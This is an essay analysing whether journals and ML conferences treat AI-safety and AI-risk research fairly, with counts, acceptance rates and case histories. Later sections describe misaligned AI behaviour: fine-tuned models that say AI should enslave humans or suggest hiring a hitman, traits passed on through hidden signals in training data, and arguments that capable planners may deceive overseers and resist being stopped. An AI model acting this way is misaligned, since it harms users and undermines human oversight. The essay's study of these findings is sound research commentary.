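Soares also wrote about the theory with Ben Levinstein, whom MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Soares and Levinstein (2017) prepared a version of their paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for a formal epistemology workshop that May. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and added that a poll had once ranked the journal second in the field for quality. The journal published it under the same title as Levinstein and Soares (2020), with Levinstein's name now first.

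An anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows how the authors made their case. They looked for problems on which they expected readers to agree. In the one that gives the paper its title, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted where you will be, and he is never wrong. In their own variant you can stay, go to Aleppo, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. The payoffs in dollars are:

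| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A causal agent treats Death's location as settled and compares the payoffs within each column. Climbing is the worst choice in all three columns, so she never climbs. But Death is always where the agent is, so the only possible results are 0, 0 and 500, and the functional agent climbs to get the 500.

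The rejected paper also used the Damascus story, but it opened with the standard puzzles and required readers to accept much more. Schwarz had called three recommendations insane: refusing blackmail, leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, and cooperating with a psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the twin case appears in the manuscript with Levinstein. In it, the authors admit that intuitions about the ordinary Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything.

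They also explain their opponents' views more slowly. Joyce had proposed a way for causal agents to handle Death in Damascus, and the manuscript works through it with numbers. Suppose survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and you are 90% sure you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you become more likely to flee. That makes fleeing less attractive, and you settle at a 50.05% chance of staying. The authors then present an objection from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. If someone offers you a truly random coin for $1, using it to choose a city gives you a 50% chance of survival. The causal agent values the coin at $499 and going without it at $500 or more, so she declines and dies. The rejected paper includes the same objection but skips the details of Joyce's method.

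The central gap was no smaller in Levinstein and Soares's paper. They say that they have no full theory of impossible suppositions, and that without one functional decision theory "will remain underspecified in important respects". The journal published the paper anyway, so an unfinished theory did not by itself rule out publication. In the manuscript's abstract, they wrote that both rival theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the printed version has only "counterexamples". Schwarz had complained that the other paper treated both rivals as plainly refuted.

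Levinstein, the academic co-author, more likely helped by knowing what other decision theorists would object to than by holding a university post. The manuscript hides the authors' names and their references to their own work, though this anonymity was weak because a referee could have found the draft online in a minute.

Nobody can separate these explanations with one pair of papers. The authors, examples, tone, referees and perhaps the journal all differed, and the NeurIPS experiments show how often two committees disagree about the same paper. The acceptance is more informative than the rejection. A journal that takes 5% of submissions on every subject would reject a typical paper 95% of the time, and one that barred the subject would reject it 100% of the time, so a rejection barely helps to tell them apart. An acceptance rules out a complete ban on this kind of decision theory at that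 journal, though a paper arguing that AI may kill everyone could still fare differently.

### MIRI's early argument about journals

Long before either paper, people around MIRI had argued about whether to write for journals at all. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) noted that MIRI, then called SIAI, had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years. He was about to become a visiting fellow there and later ran it. He thought publishing would impress donors, make the institute's views look less "cult-like", save staff from answering the same basic questions, draw in capable researchers, and invite useful criticism.

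Schwarz's report later made many of the same points as Muehlhauser's advice. Muehlhauser advised authors to learn the style of the field, cite the right literature, and use the field's vocabulary unless they could justify a new one. Yudkowsky, for example, had given "volition" a new sense to describe what philosophers already discussed as informed desire. Muehlhauser judged that Yudkowsky's earlier paper on decision theory came closer to the expected style than his other work but was "still not quite there yet". He recommended finding an established academic as co-author and starting with less prestigious journals. He wrote that authors might try *The Journal of Philosophy* after a few successes, but should not get their hopes up.

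In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would have to write a separate essay for people who actually wanted to understand the ideas. He saw the real audience as the general public and competent AI researchers. Muehlhauser replied that those researchers read journals too, and that philosophers' jargon often marks useful distinctions.

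A few weeks later, Muehlhauser (2011) gave the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*: articles on websites had drawn more attention, journal articles took a lot of time and money, journals were averse to novelty and reviewers were biased, and it was easier to work through academics who already knew the system. One reply supported the first point by citing a Rutgers dissertation that listed Yudkowsky's online *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration alongside Mill and Rawls. Another pointed out that referees' criticism usually makes a paper better.

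Muehlhauser gave no example of a biased review. An institute without journal publications had little experience of its own to draw on, and researchers who expect bias can keep their papers out of journals as effectively as biased referees would. Only one of his four points concerned unfair treatment, and the other three would apply even if every referee were fair. So MIRI, which later made not publishing its research the default, isn't a simple example of a group that journals shut out.

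### Philosophy of AI in 2026

Philosophers who work on AI inside universities also describe themselves as marginal. In October 2026, Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University wrote that philosophical work on AI and computing "has often sat on the margins of the discipline", with a partial exception for logicians and philosophers of mind. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quoted him on the philosophy news site Daily Nous when announcing *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual series that Lazar edits. Lazar blames isolation, saying that many philosophers of AI have worked largely on their own, "without a real community around them". Such isolation would make qualified referees hard to find, even for editors who wanted to publish the work.

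The series has a yearly conference in Washington, and the Cosmos Institute is offering a $10,000 prize for a manuscript on AI and philosophy. Lazar also encourages everyone who submits a paper to post the draft on arXiv, so that people outside philosophy can read it before peer review is finished. The first call for submissions was open when Weinberg wrote, and there are no acceptances or rejections yet by which to judge the series.

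## What machine learning conferences accept

The histories of a few papers can't show how a whole field fares. Conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept, though, so researchers can count how many are about AI safety and see what kind of safety research gets in. The most recent count covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and comes from Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*

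### The growth of safety research

Four of the ten conferences cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language technology (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three are smaller conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro included only main-track papers, the principal set of reviewed papers at each conference.

They count a paper as AI safety if it tries to understand, align or secure very capable AI to prevent it from pursuing the wrong goals, escaping human control, serving malicious users or causing a catastrophe, such as by helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The definition follows the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, because companies act on the dangers listed there. In borderline cases, research that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model. Attacks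 on language models count, but attacks on narrow image classifiers don't. Papers on social bias in language models usually count as ethics.

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract alone. In the first stage, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, since the second stage could remove a wrong paper but couldn't recover one the first stage had missed. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics. In the second stage, another version of the model reread those papers with longer instructions and rated how central the concern was to each, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. They dropped every paper rated 1, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

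To check the labels, they ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. In the second they agreed on 85%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass the second stage, so two models guessing at the same rates would already agree on about 72%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first stage and only 0.46 for the second. (A measure that copes better with lopsided labels gave 0.79 for the second.)

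One of the two researchers then judged the disagreements by hand, siding with the study's model in 29 of 34 disputes about how central the concern was, but in only 12 of 30 about the first-stage screening. In the other 18 screening disputes, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped, the kind of mistake the second stage is meant to catch. The exact totals are therefore somewhat uncertain, but errors of this size are very unlikely to have produced the trend.

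The number of accepted safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Ethics grew only a little faster than the conferences themselves, and in 2025 safety overtook it, when ethics had 1,213 papers. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, so the large technical conferences don't refuse safety research as such.

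Silva and Oduro think AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, particularly anti-Blackness, not whether conferences are biased against safety research. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representative of all humanity. From this they predicted that safety research would leave out harm to Black people.

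Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They also found 254 papers that focus on race, nearly all of them in the ethics class. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers, and only 3 of them describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva and Oduro conclude that a field that claims to protect humanity excludes harms that Black people already suffer, and that its narrow scope could become the default for evaluating AI. They concede that their definition puts most work on social bias in the ethics class, so they also counted vocabulary and venues.

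Growiec might not agree that the field is dominant. But both views could be right, because most of the accepted safety papers have little to do with catastrophe.

### What the accepted safety papers study

Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper one main subject. The table shows the three largest subjects and some smaller ones, including those closest to the arguments about AI takeover.

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
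|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems too capable to check directly) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
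| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |

The top three topics make up 72% of the papers. Scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, control, and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro found this surprising, given how central catastrophe is to the field's public case.

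Even these figures may overstate how often conference reviewers have to think about extinction. A paper on the inner workings of a toy model counts as safety research whether or not it mentions any danger, and 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, but they didn't count abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk. Their figures therefore don't show how many of the 2,182 abstracts mention human extinction.

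Conferences could produce this pattern by welcoming experiments on today's models and turning away papers about takeover, but there are also more mundane explanations. Each paper has only one main subject, so a red-teaming paper that tests whether a model deceives its users may be counted only as red-teaming. Control became a research programme only around the end of 2023, so there could have been hardly any papers on it for most of the period.

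Silva and Oduro's main-track count excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often benchmarks, so some of the missing papers may be in those tracks. Alignment researchers also post much of their work on forums and never submit it.

Conferences accepted roughly as many agent foundations papers in 2025 as in 2020, about 8 compared with 6. Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared", but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. These numbers are consistent with a preference for data, since 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, but also with the number of theorists having stayed small.

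Earlier counts found a similar gap. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research published up to November 2023. They searched the indexes Web of Science and Scopus for AI terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to eleven influential ones. They screened the abstracts and then the full texts, which cut the 2,783 papers to 383, and sorted those by the risk each one addresses. The most common of their eight types of risk was noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that confuse a classifier. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, which included the papers on superintelligence and existential risk.

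This ranking is partly a product of their search, because searching for "robust" returns many papers on robustness to noise. They were also making a case that safety is much broader than existential risk, and that equating the two could put off researchers who don't share that worry. If they are right about this, a paper framed around extinction may lose some goodwill even among people who work on safety.

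Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, covered publications up to 2019. They found few papers on interruptibility (whether people can stop a running system) or reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in its measure of success). They noted that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts. They suggested that the gap could be due to some organisations' decisions not to publish, a cause that would not involve referees.

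Estimates of how much safety research there is depend heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use a wider definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage put only 27% under safety. It put 31% under reliability, 10% under ethics and 32% under everything else, often because a paper used safety terms in another sense. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, at 81%.

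### Why accepted papers can't measure bias

A conference programme lists the accepted papers but not the rejected ones, so readers can't use it to work out the acceptance rate for a topic. If a conference accepted 30 papers on AI takeover out of 100 submitted, the rate would be 30%, which would be normal at ICLR, but if researchers had submitted 300, it would be 10%, and the authors would have good reason to ask why.

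The count of 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk has the same problem, since they could come from about 93 submissions at a 30% acceptance rate or from 280 at 10%. Conferences that receive tens of thousands of papers a year could have received either number without anyone noticing. Even if the rate was 10%, the submissions might have been weaker than average.

Growth in accepted papers is a little more informative. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of accepted papers that were about safety rose 13-fold. That share equals safety's share of submissions multiplied by the ratio of the safety acceptance rate to the overall acceptance rate. If safety's share of submissions had stayed the same, that ratio would have had to rise 13-fold. If the conferences accepted a quarter of all papers in both years, they would have had to accept fewer than 8% of safety papers in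 2020, even if they accepted every one in 2025. That isn't believable, so much of the growth must come from researchers submitting more safety papers.

Reviewers becoming more favorable to safety papers could still have contributed to the increase. If the acceptance rate for these papers had risen from 10% to 25%, that would explain a factor of 2.5, and growth in submissions would have to explain the remaining factor of about 5. The count of accepted papers is equally consistent with this scenario and with one in which reviewers' attitudes didn't change.

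### Acceptance rates by subject at ICLR

ICLR's public records are the best source for real acceptance rates because they include rejected papers. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR's 2021 to 2026 conferences. They used software to group the papers into topics by title and abstract, then calculated acceptance rates for the 146 topics with enough papers.

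The average acceptance rate was 30.4%. The lowest was 18.3%, for papers on recognition, and the highest was 46.0%, for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. If ICLR accepted 20% of papers on AI takeover, that figure alone would be little evidence of bias, because some uncontroversial topics, such as image recognition, have similarly low rates.

Xu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for safety or alignment. The nearest subject area that authors could choose in 2024 was "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy", which had 535 papers according to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of how reviewers use ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues shorten the name to "Societal/Fairness" and find that the area is among the three with the most extreme disadvantages. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that safety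 papers do worse, but it is weak evidence. The area combined safety with two larger subjects from ethics, and Xu and colleagues warn that its result may partly reflect an unclear definition. Interpretability researchers could also have chosen a different area.

An older analysis, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), suggests the opposite. It grouped the submissions to ICLR 2020 and found the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, among papers on black-box adversarial attacks, in which an attacker fools a model without seeing inside it. These papers count as safety research under a broad definition. But the group may have been tiny, since 8 acceptances out of 15 would give the same rate.

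Xu and colleagues also compared papers with the same average reviewer score. Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 29.6% overall, but 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. These are the extremes of 55 topics, and the typical gap between two topics at that score was only about 6 percentage points in 2026. A paper's topic helped predict the decision even after they allowed for the score, though the statistical evidence for this is only moderate.

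Such a gap isn't necessarily unfair. Reviewers in one field may give higher scores than reviewers in another for equally good work, and the area chairs who make the recommendations may rightly correct for this. The comparison could reveal area chairs' bias against a topic, but not reviewers' bias, which would already have affected the scores, so a safety paper and a vision paper that both score 5 may not be equally good.

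Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics with ten established ones whose growth had stalled. In 2025 ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers on the growing topics and 27.5% on the established ones. In 2026 the rates were 32.5% and 24.6%. This is evidence against the idea that papers are rejected because reviewers dislike anything new. However, a topic had to attract at least 50 papers in 2026 to count as growing, so these were fashionable subjects. Papers on a subject that only a handful of people study, such as agent foundations, might do much worse.

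Xu and colleagues recount that the organisers of ACL 2023 matched reviewers to papers by type of contribution. Papers with unusual types of contribution had previously been at a disadvantage, but after the change they did slightly better than the rest. This suggests that a shortage of suitable reviewers can look like prejudice, and that a conference can fix the problem without changing anyone's opinions.

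The acceptance rate for safety papers depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the 19,525 valid submissions but 38.9% of the 13,763 that received a decision, since authors withdrew thousands of papers before that point. If harsh reviews lead safety researchers to withdraw papers more often than others do, a rate based only on papers that received a decision would not show it.

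It would not be hard to apply Silva and Oduro's classification to all of ICLR's submissions, including the rejected and withdrawn ones, and compare acceptance rates. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. With 1,000 safety submissions, chance alone would move a 30% acceptance rate by about 3 points either way, so even a modest disadvantage would show. With the 93 submissions imagined above for scheming, control and the other two subjects, the margin would be about 9 points. The subjects most likely to suffer from topic bias therefore have too few submissions to measure it well.

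The same test isn't possible at NeurIPS, where rejected authors choose whether to make their reviews public. Xu and colleagues tried it on the 2024 conference and found public reviews for 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones.

### Safety and ethics researchers as each other's reviewers

If some reviewers do hold a paper's subject against it, one plausible reason is the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe what they call the distraction argument, that worrying about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. A reviewer who believes this may think a paper on AI takeover is harmful as well as wrong. ICLR put safety and fairness in one area in 2024, so a reviewer with this view could easily have received such a paper.

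Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship to see how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used each paper's keywords to classify it as safety or ethics. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships connect people from the same side. Chains of co-authors connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

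The divide is real but partial, since about half of the authors in the network had published on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also stress that very few people connect the two sides, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration probably comes from how co-authorship works in general, with a few prolific people having many co-authors.

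None of this is evidence about reviewing, because people who never write papers together can still judge each other's work fairly, and Roytburg and Miller had no data on reviews. They recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, which might reduce the mistrust or might let more reviewers act on it.

Silva and Oduro counted only 63 safety papers among the 1,708 that the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO accepted over six years. The conferences may have rejected many more, or safety researchers may prefer to submit to NeurIPS.

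### AAAI's special track on alignment

One large conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had a special track on AI alignment with its own reviewing process in 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 call for papers, AAAI (2025) wrote that it wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

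The scope includes modelling human preferences, overseeing and controlling capable systems, robustness, interpretability, evaluation, governance, and ways for people affected by AI to help choose its values. It also explicitly includes superintelligence and the question of how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence in some respects. Editors and organisers who found the subject too frightening or too silly would be unlikely to list it.

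Reviewers for the track judge whether a paper addresses a central problem of alignment and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. Judging either requires knowledge of the field, so the track should help with the shortage of qualified reviewers. The other two criteria are novelty and quality of evaluation. A new perspective or analysis can count as novel, which leaves some room for theory. But the evaluation must also prove that the paper's approach is useful, which may be hard to do for a purely philosophical argument about takeover.

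The 2026 programme did include work that wasn't about training or attacking models. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a session on the safety, oversight and governance of advanced AI. One talk was about systems for reporting harms from general-purpose AI. Another argued that regulators could probably detect developers who split up their computing to avoid oversight.

A separate track also has a drawback. AAAI doesn't transfer papers between it and the main track, so authors have to choose one at the start. If the separate track rejects an alignment paper, the main track can't consider it that year, even if general machine learning reviewers would have rated it well.

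The alignment track would be a good test of topic bias if AAAI published its acceptance rate. If alignment papers did much better with specialist reviewers than similar papers did in the main track, that would suggest a problem with ordinary reviewing. AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the 2026 main track, of which about 23,000 went on to review, but gives no figures for the alignment track. Paper numbers on the track's 2026 talk schedule go up to at least 696, so if AAAI numbered the submissions in order, there were probably around 700 or more. The track's 2025 papers fill an AAAI issue of 586 pages, enough for about 65 papers of nine pages each. These figures come from different years, so they can't be combined into a meaningful acceptance rate.

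AAAI will run its AI alignment track again at its next conference, in February 2027. Its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* set 30 November 2026 as the date for telling authors whether their papers were accepted.

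## What Nature, Science and other leading journals have published on AI risk

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People who suspect journals of hostility towards work on AI risk can cite that headline, which is more direct evidence of editors' views than Growiec's guess that they fear the subject of extinction. Since then, however, *Nature* has published experiments on models that turn malicious, and *Science* has published warnings about losing control of AI.

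### The editorial and its critics

Four weeks before the editorial, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Nature*'s editors thought such warnings did harm, and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate, while people already harmed by AI had little say.

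Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in *PNAS*, another leading general science journal. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, those who read about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the editorial's claim, though lawmakers with little time may behave differently from people answering a survey.

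*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) was the fullest reply and appeared within a month. Huw Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly was its director at the time, so both had an interest in the subject being taken seriously. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two kinds of risk at once. More seriously, they argued that *Nature* had misjudged how much harm being wrong could do, since the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They compared *Nature*'s editors to the managers who overruled engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

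Price and Connelly suggest the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That is 28,000 times stricter than the 0.28% threshold in Growiec and Prettner's model, partly because Price and Connelly leave out what people would gain from AI. Without taking a side on how dangerous AI is, they argue that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger when some of the field's leading scientists were warning of it. Their argument is a good answer to the charge of "fearmongering", but a weaker one to the editors' point about who benefits from the warnings, since a warning can be both correct and useful to the companies that repeat it.

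Brauner and Chan (2023) took the same middle position that summer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an opinion piece for *Time*. They accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe but said this was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

### Editorials, comments and research papers

An editorial gives the view of a journal's staff, and no outside referee has to approve it. Editors commission Comment articles from outside writers, or pick them from proposals, largely because the subject is timely and the writer is worth hearing. They may also consult referees. Researchers who submit a paper have to convince referees that their findings are new and sound. Research papers are therefore better evidence than editorials of what editors will accept, although editorials show more directly what editors think.

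*Nature*'s editorial was about public warnings and their effect on regulation, and it didn't announce that the journal would turn down research on extinction. Still, full-time staff at *Nature* decide which manuscripts go to referees, so their attitudes matter more than they would at a journal where working academics do the screening. The people who write the editorials may not be the ones who screen papers on machine learning, though. The headline could also have led some researchers to submit papers on AI takeover elsewhere instead of to *Nature*.

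### Two policy articles in Science

Within eleven months of the editorial, *Science* published two articles that treated loss of control over AI as a serious danger. Both appeared in Policy Forum, its section for policy commentary.

The earlier one, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, April 2024), was about AI systems that plan far ahead. Cohen and colleagues argue that if a system is trained with rewards that people can withhold, and it is capable enough, it has an incentive to deceive those people and prevent them from intervening. They think long-term planning systems in general have this incentive, and that safety tests are unlikely to reveal it in the most capable ones. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

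Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) posted the first version of the other article in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They argue that the reward signals used in training usually fail to capture everything developers want, so an AI system may pursue the wrong goals and resist attempts to stop it. The system might not have to seize power, because competition could push companies and armies to give power to it, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

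"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. It called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also proposed that developers of the most powerful systems be required to show that the risks were acceptable, and that governments prepare to license such systems or halt their development. The article has no new data, but it has several pages of the "actionable" pathways that one of Growiec's referees had complained were missing from his paper.

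Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. The University of Oxford (2024) listed the "notable co-authors" in its notes for journalists, starting with Geoffrey Hinton, whom it described as the world's most-cited computer scientist. Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell had also signed the April article.

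The Hebrew University lists Cohen and colleagues' article as peer-reviewed, and Oxford lists *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* as peer-reviewed too. We can't tell from either record what the referees were asked to judge. Referees of a policy commentary may well check whether the argument is reasonable and the facts are right, without expecting a new result. The two articles show that *Science*'s editors were willing to print the word "extinction", but they don't show how a research paper on the subject would fare.

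### The emergent misalignment experiment

In January 2026 *Nature* published a full research paper on alignment, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). It describes an unintended effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

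As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. More surprisingly, it also gave harmful answers to questions about other things, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They chose eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score how harmful each answer was. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and the fine-tuned one gave them about 20% of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

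The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This suggests that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the code. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to comply didn't become broadly malicious, and the models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

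The *Nature* paper adds an experiment with no code in the training data. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers, and it often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh GPT-4o on the lists alone. This model also gave malicious answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. They also found the effect in a separate experiment on a model that had never been trained to follow instructions or behave well, so the effect can't simply be a side effect of that training.

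Betley and colleagues posted their first results in February 2025, and the conference ICML published the original study that year. *Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April, accepted the extended paper seven months later, on 19 November, and put it online on 14 January 2026. By then other teams had reproduced the effect in many models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and other data.

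### What Nature's referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, so readers can see both sides of the argument in full, which they can't in Growiec's case or Schwarz's.

Two of the three referees wrote a report together, so *Nature* received two separate opinions. Referee 1 knew the alignment literature well and called the question of how models acquire values at odds with ours "extremely important". This referee thought the subject belonged in a widely read journal, not only at specialist conferences, and recommended acceptance after one round of revision.

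Referee 2 found the work "original, but of questionable significance", and asked whether anyone would realistically train a model on insecure code, why the effect occurred and how to prevent it. The referee also pointed out that the effect was much weaker on a second set of 48 questions, at about 3% or less in every model except GPT-4o. The authors responded with tests at other settings and new results for GPT-4.1, which showed a stronger effect. They relied on the follow-up studies to address other kinds of training data and possible defences.

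After the first revision, Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations". Earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Referee 2 thought the new finding was therefore unsurprising, since a small dataset could switch refusals off everywhere. The authors replied that this was a misunderstanding, because a model that no longer refuses helps people who want to do harm, while their models gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for them. Their comparison with jailbroken models supports them on this point.

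Referee 2 also disliked the word "emergent", which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems, and warned the authors not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". The authors kept the term and cited a widely used definition from research on language models. They declined to test defences themselves. The file contains no third round of reports, so the editors seem to have accepted the paper without Referee 2's approval.

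The editors published the paper despite a detailed negative report, which seems unlikely if they were looking for an excuse to reject work on alignment. Referee 2's objections were about novelty, explanation and terminology, and a referee could have raised them about a paper on any kind of model behaviour. Referee 2 did not call the subject alarmist or unscientific.

Posting the preprint early helped the authors a good deal. Other teams had already built on it, so the authors could answer requests for more evidence by citing work that had not existed when they submitted. Referee 1 took this activity as a sign that the finding mattered, while Referee 2 gave it little weight because most of it had not been peer reviewed. Theoretical papers about a future catastrophe can't count on such help, because nobody can replicate the catastrophe.

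### A second alignment paper in Nature

A few months later *Nature* published another surprising result about training data, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had posted the previous July as *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. In the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, they report that the student picked up the teacher's trait even after they had removed references to it from the data.

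The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, such as GPT-4.1. According to the press release carried by Nature Asia (2026), the researchers acknowledged that traits like a favourite animal are simple and that more complex ones need further study.

*Nature* promoted its papers on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Each had a News & Views article, a commentary that explains a new paper to readers outside its field. Nature Asia's press release on emergent misalignment, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), links to the one on that paper. *Nature* publishes these commentaries for only a minority of its papers, so the editors evidently thought both papers would interest a wide readership.

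### A survey and a special issue

Specialist journals have published work that deals with extinction more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025 and reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Growiec's referees had dismissed his probabilities as subjective. The probabilities in the survey are just as subjective, but together they are data on what thousands of researchers believe, and a referee can check how Grace and colleagues collected them.

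In 2018, the same journal had published a smaller survey in which Grace and colleagues also asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. At least one established AI journal was therefore open to the subject five years before *Nature*'s editorial.

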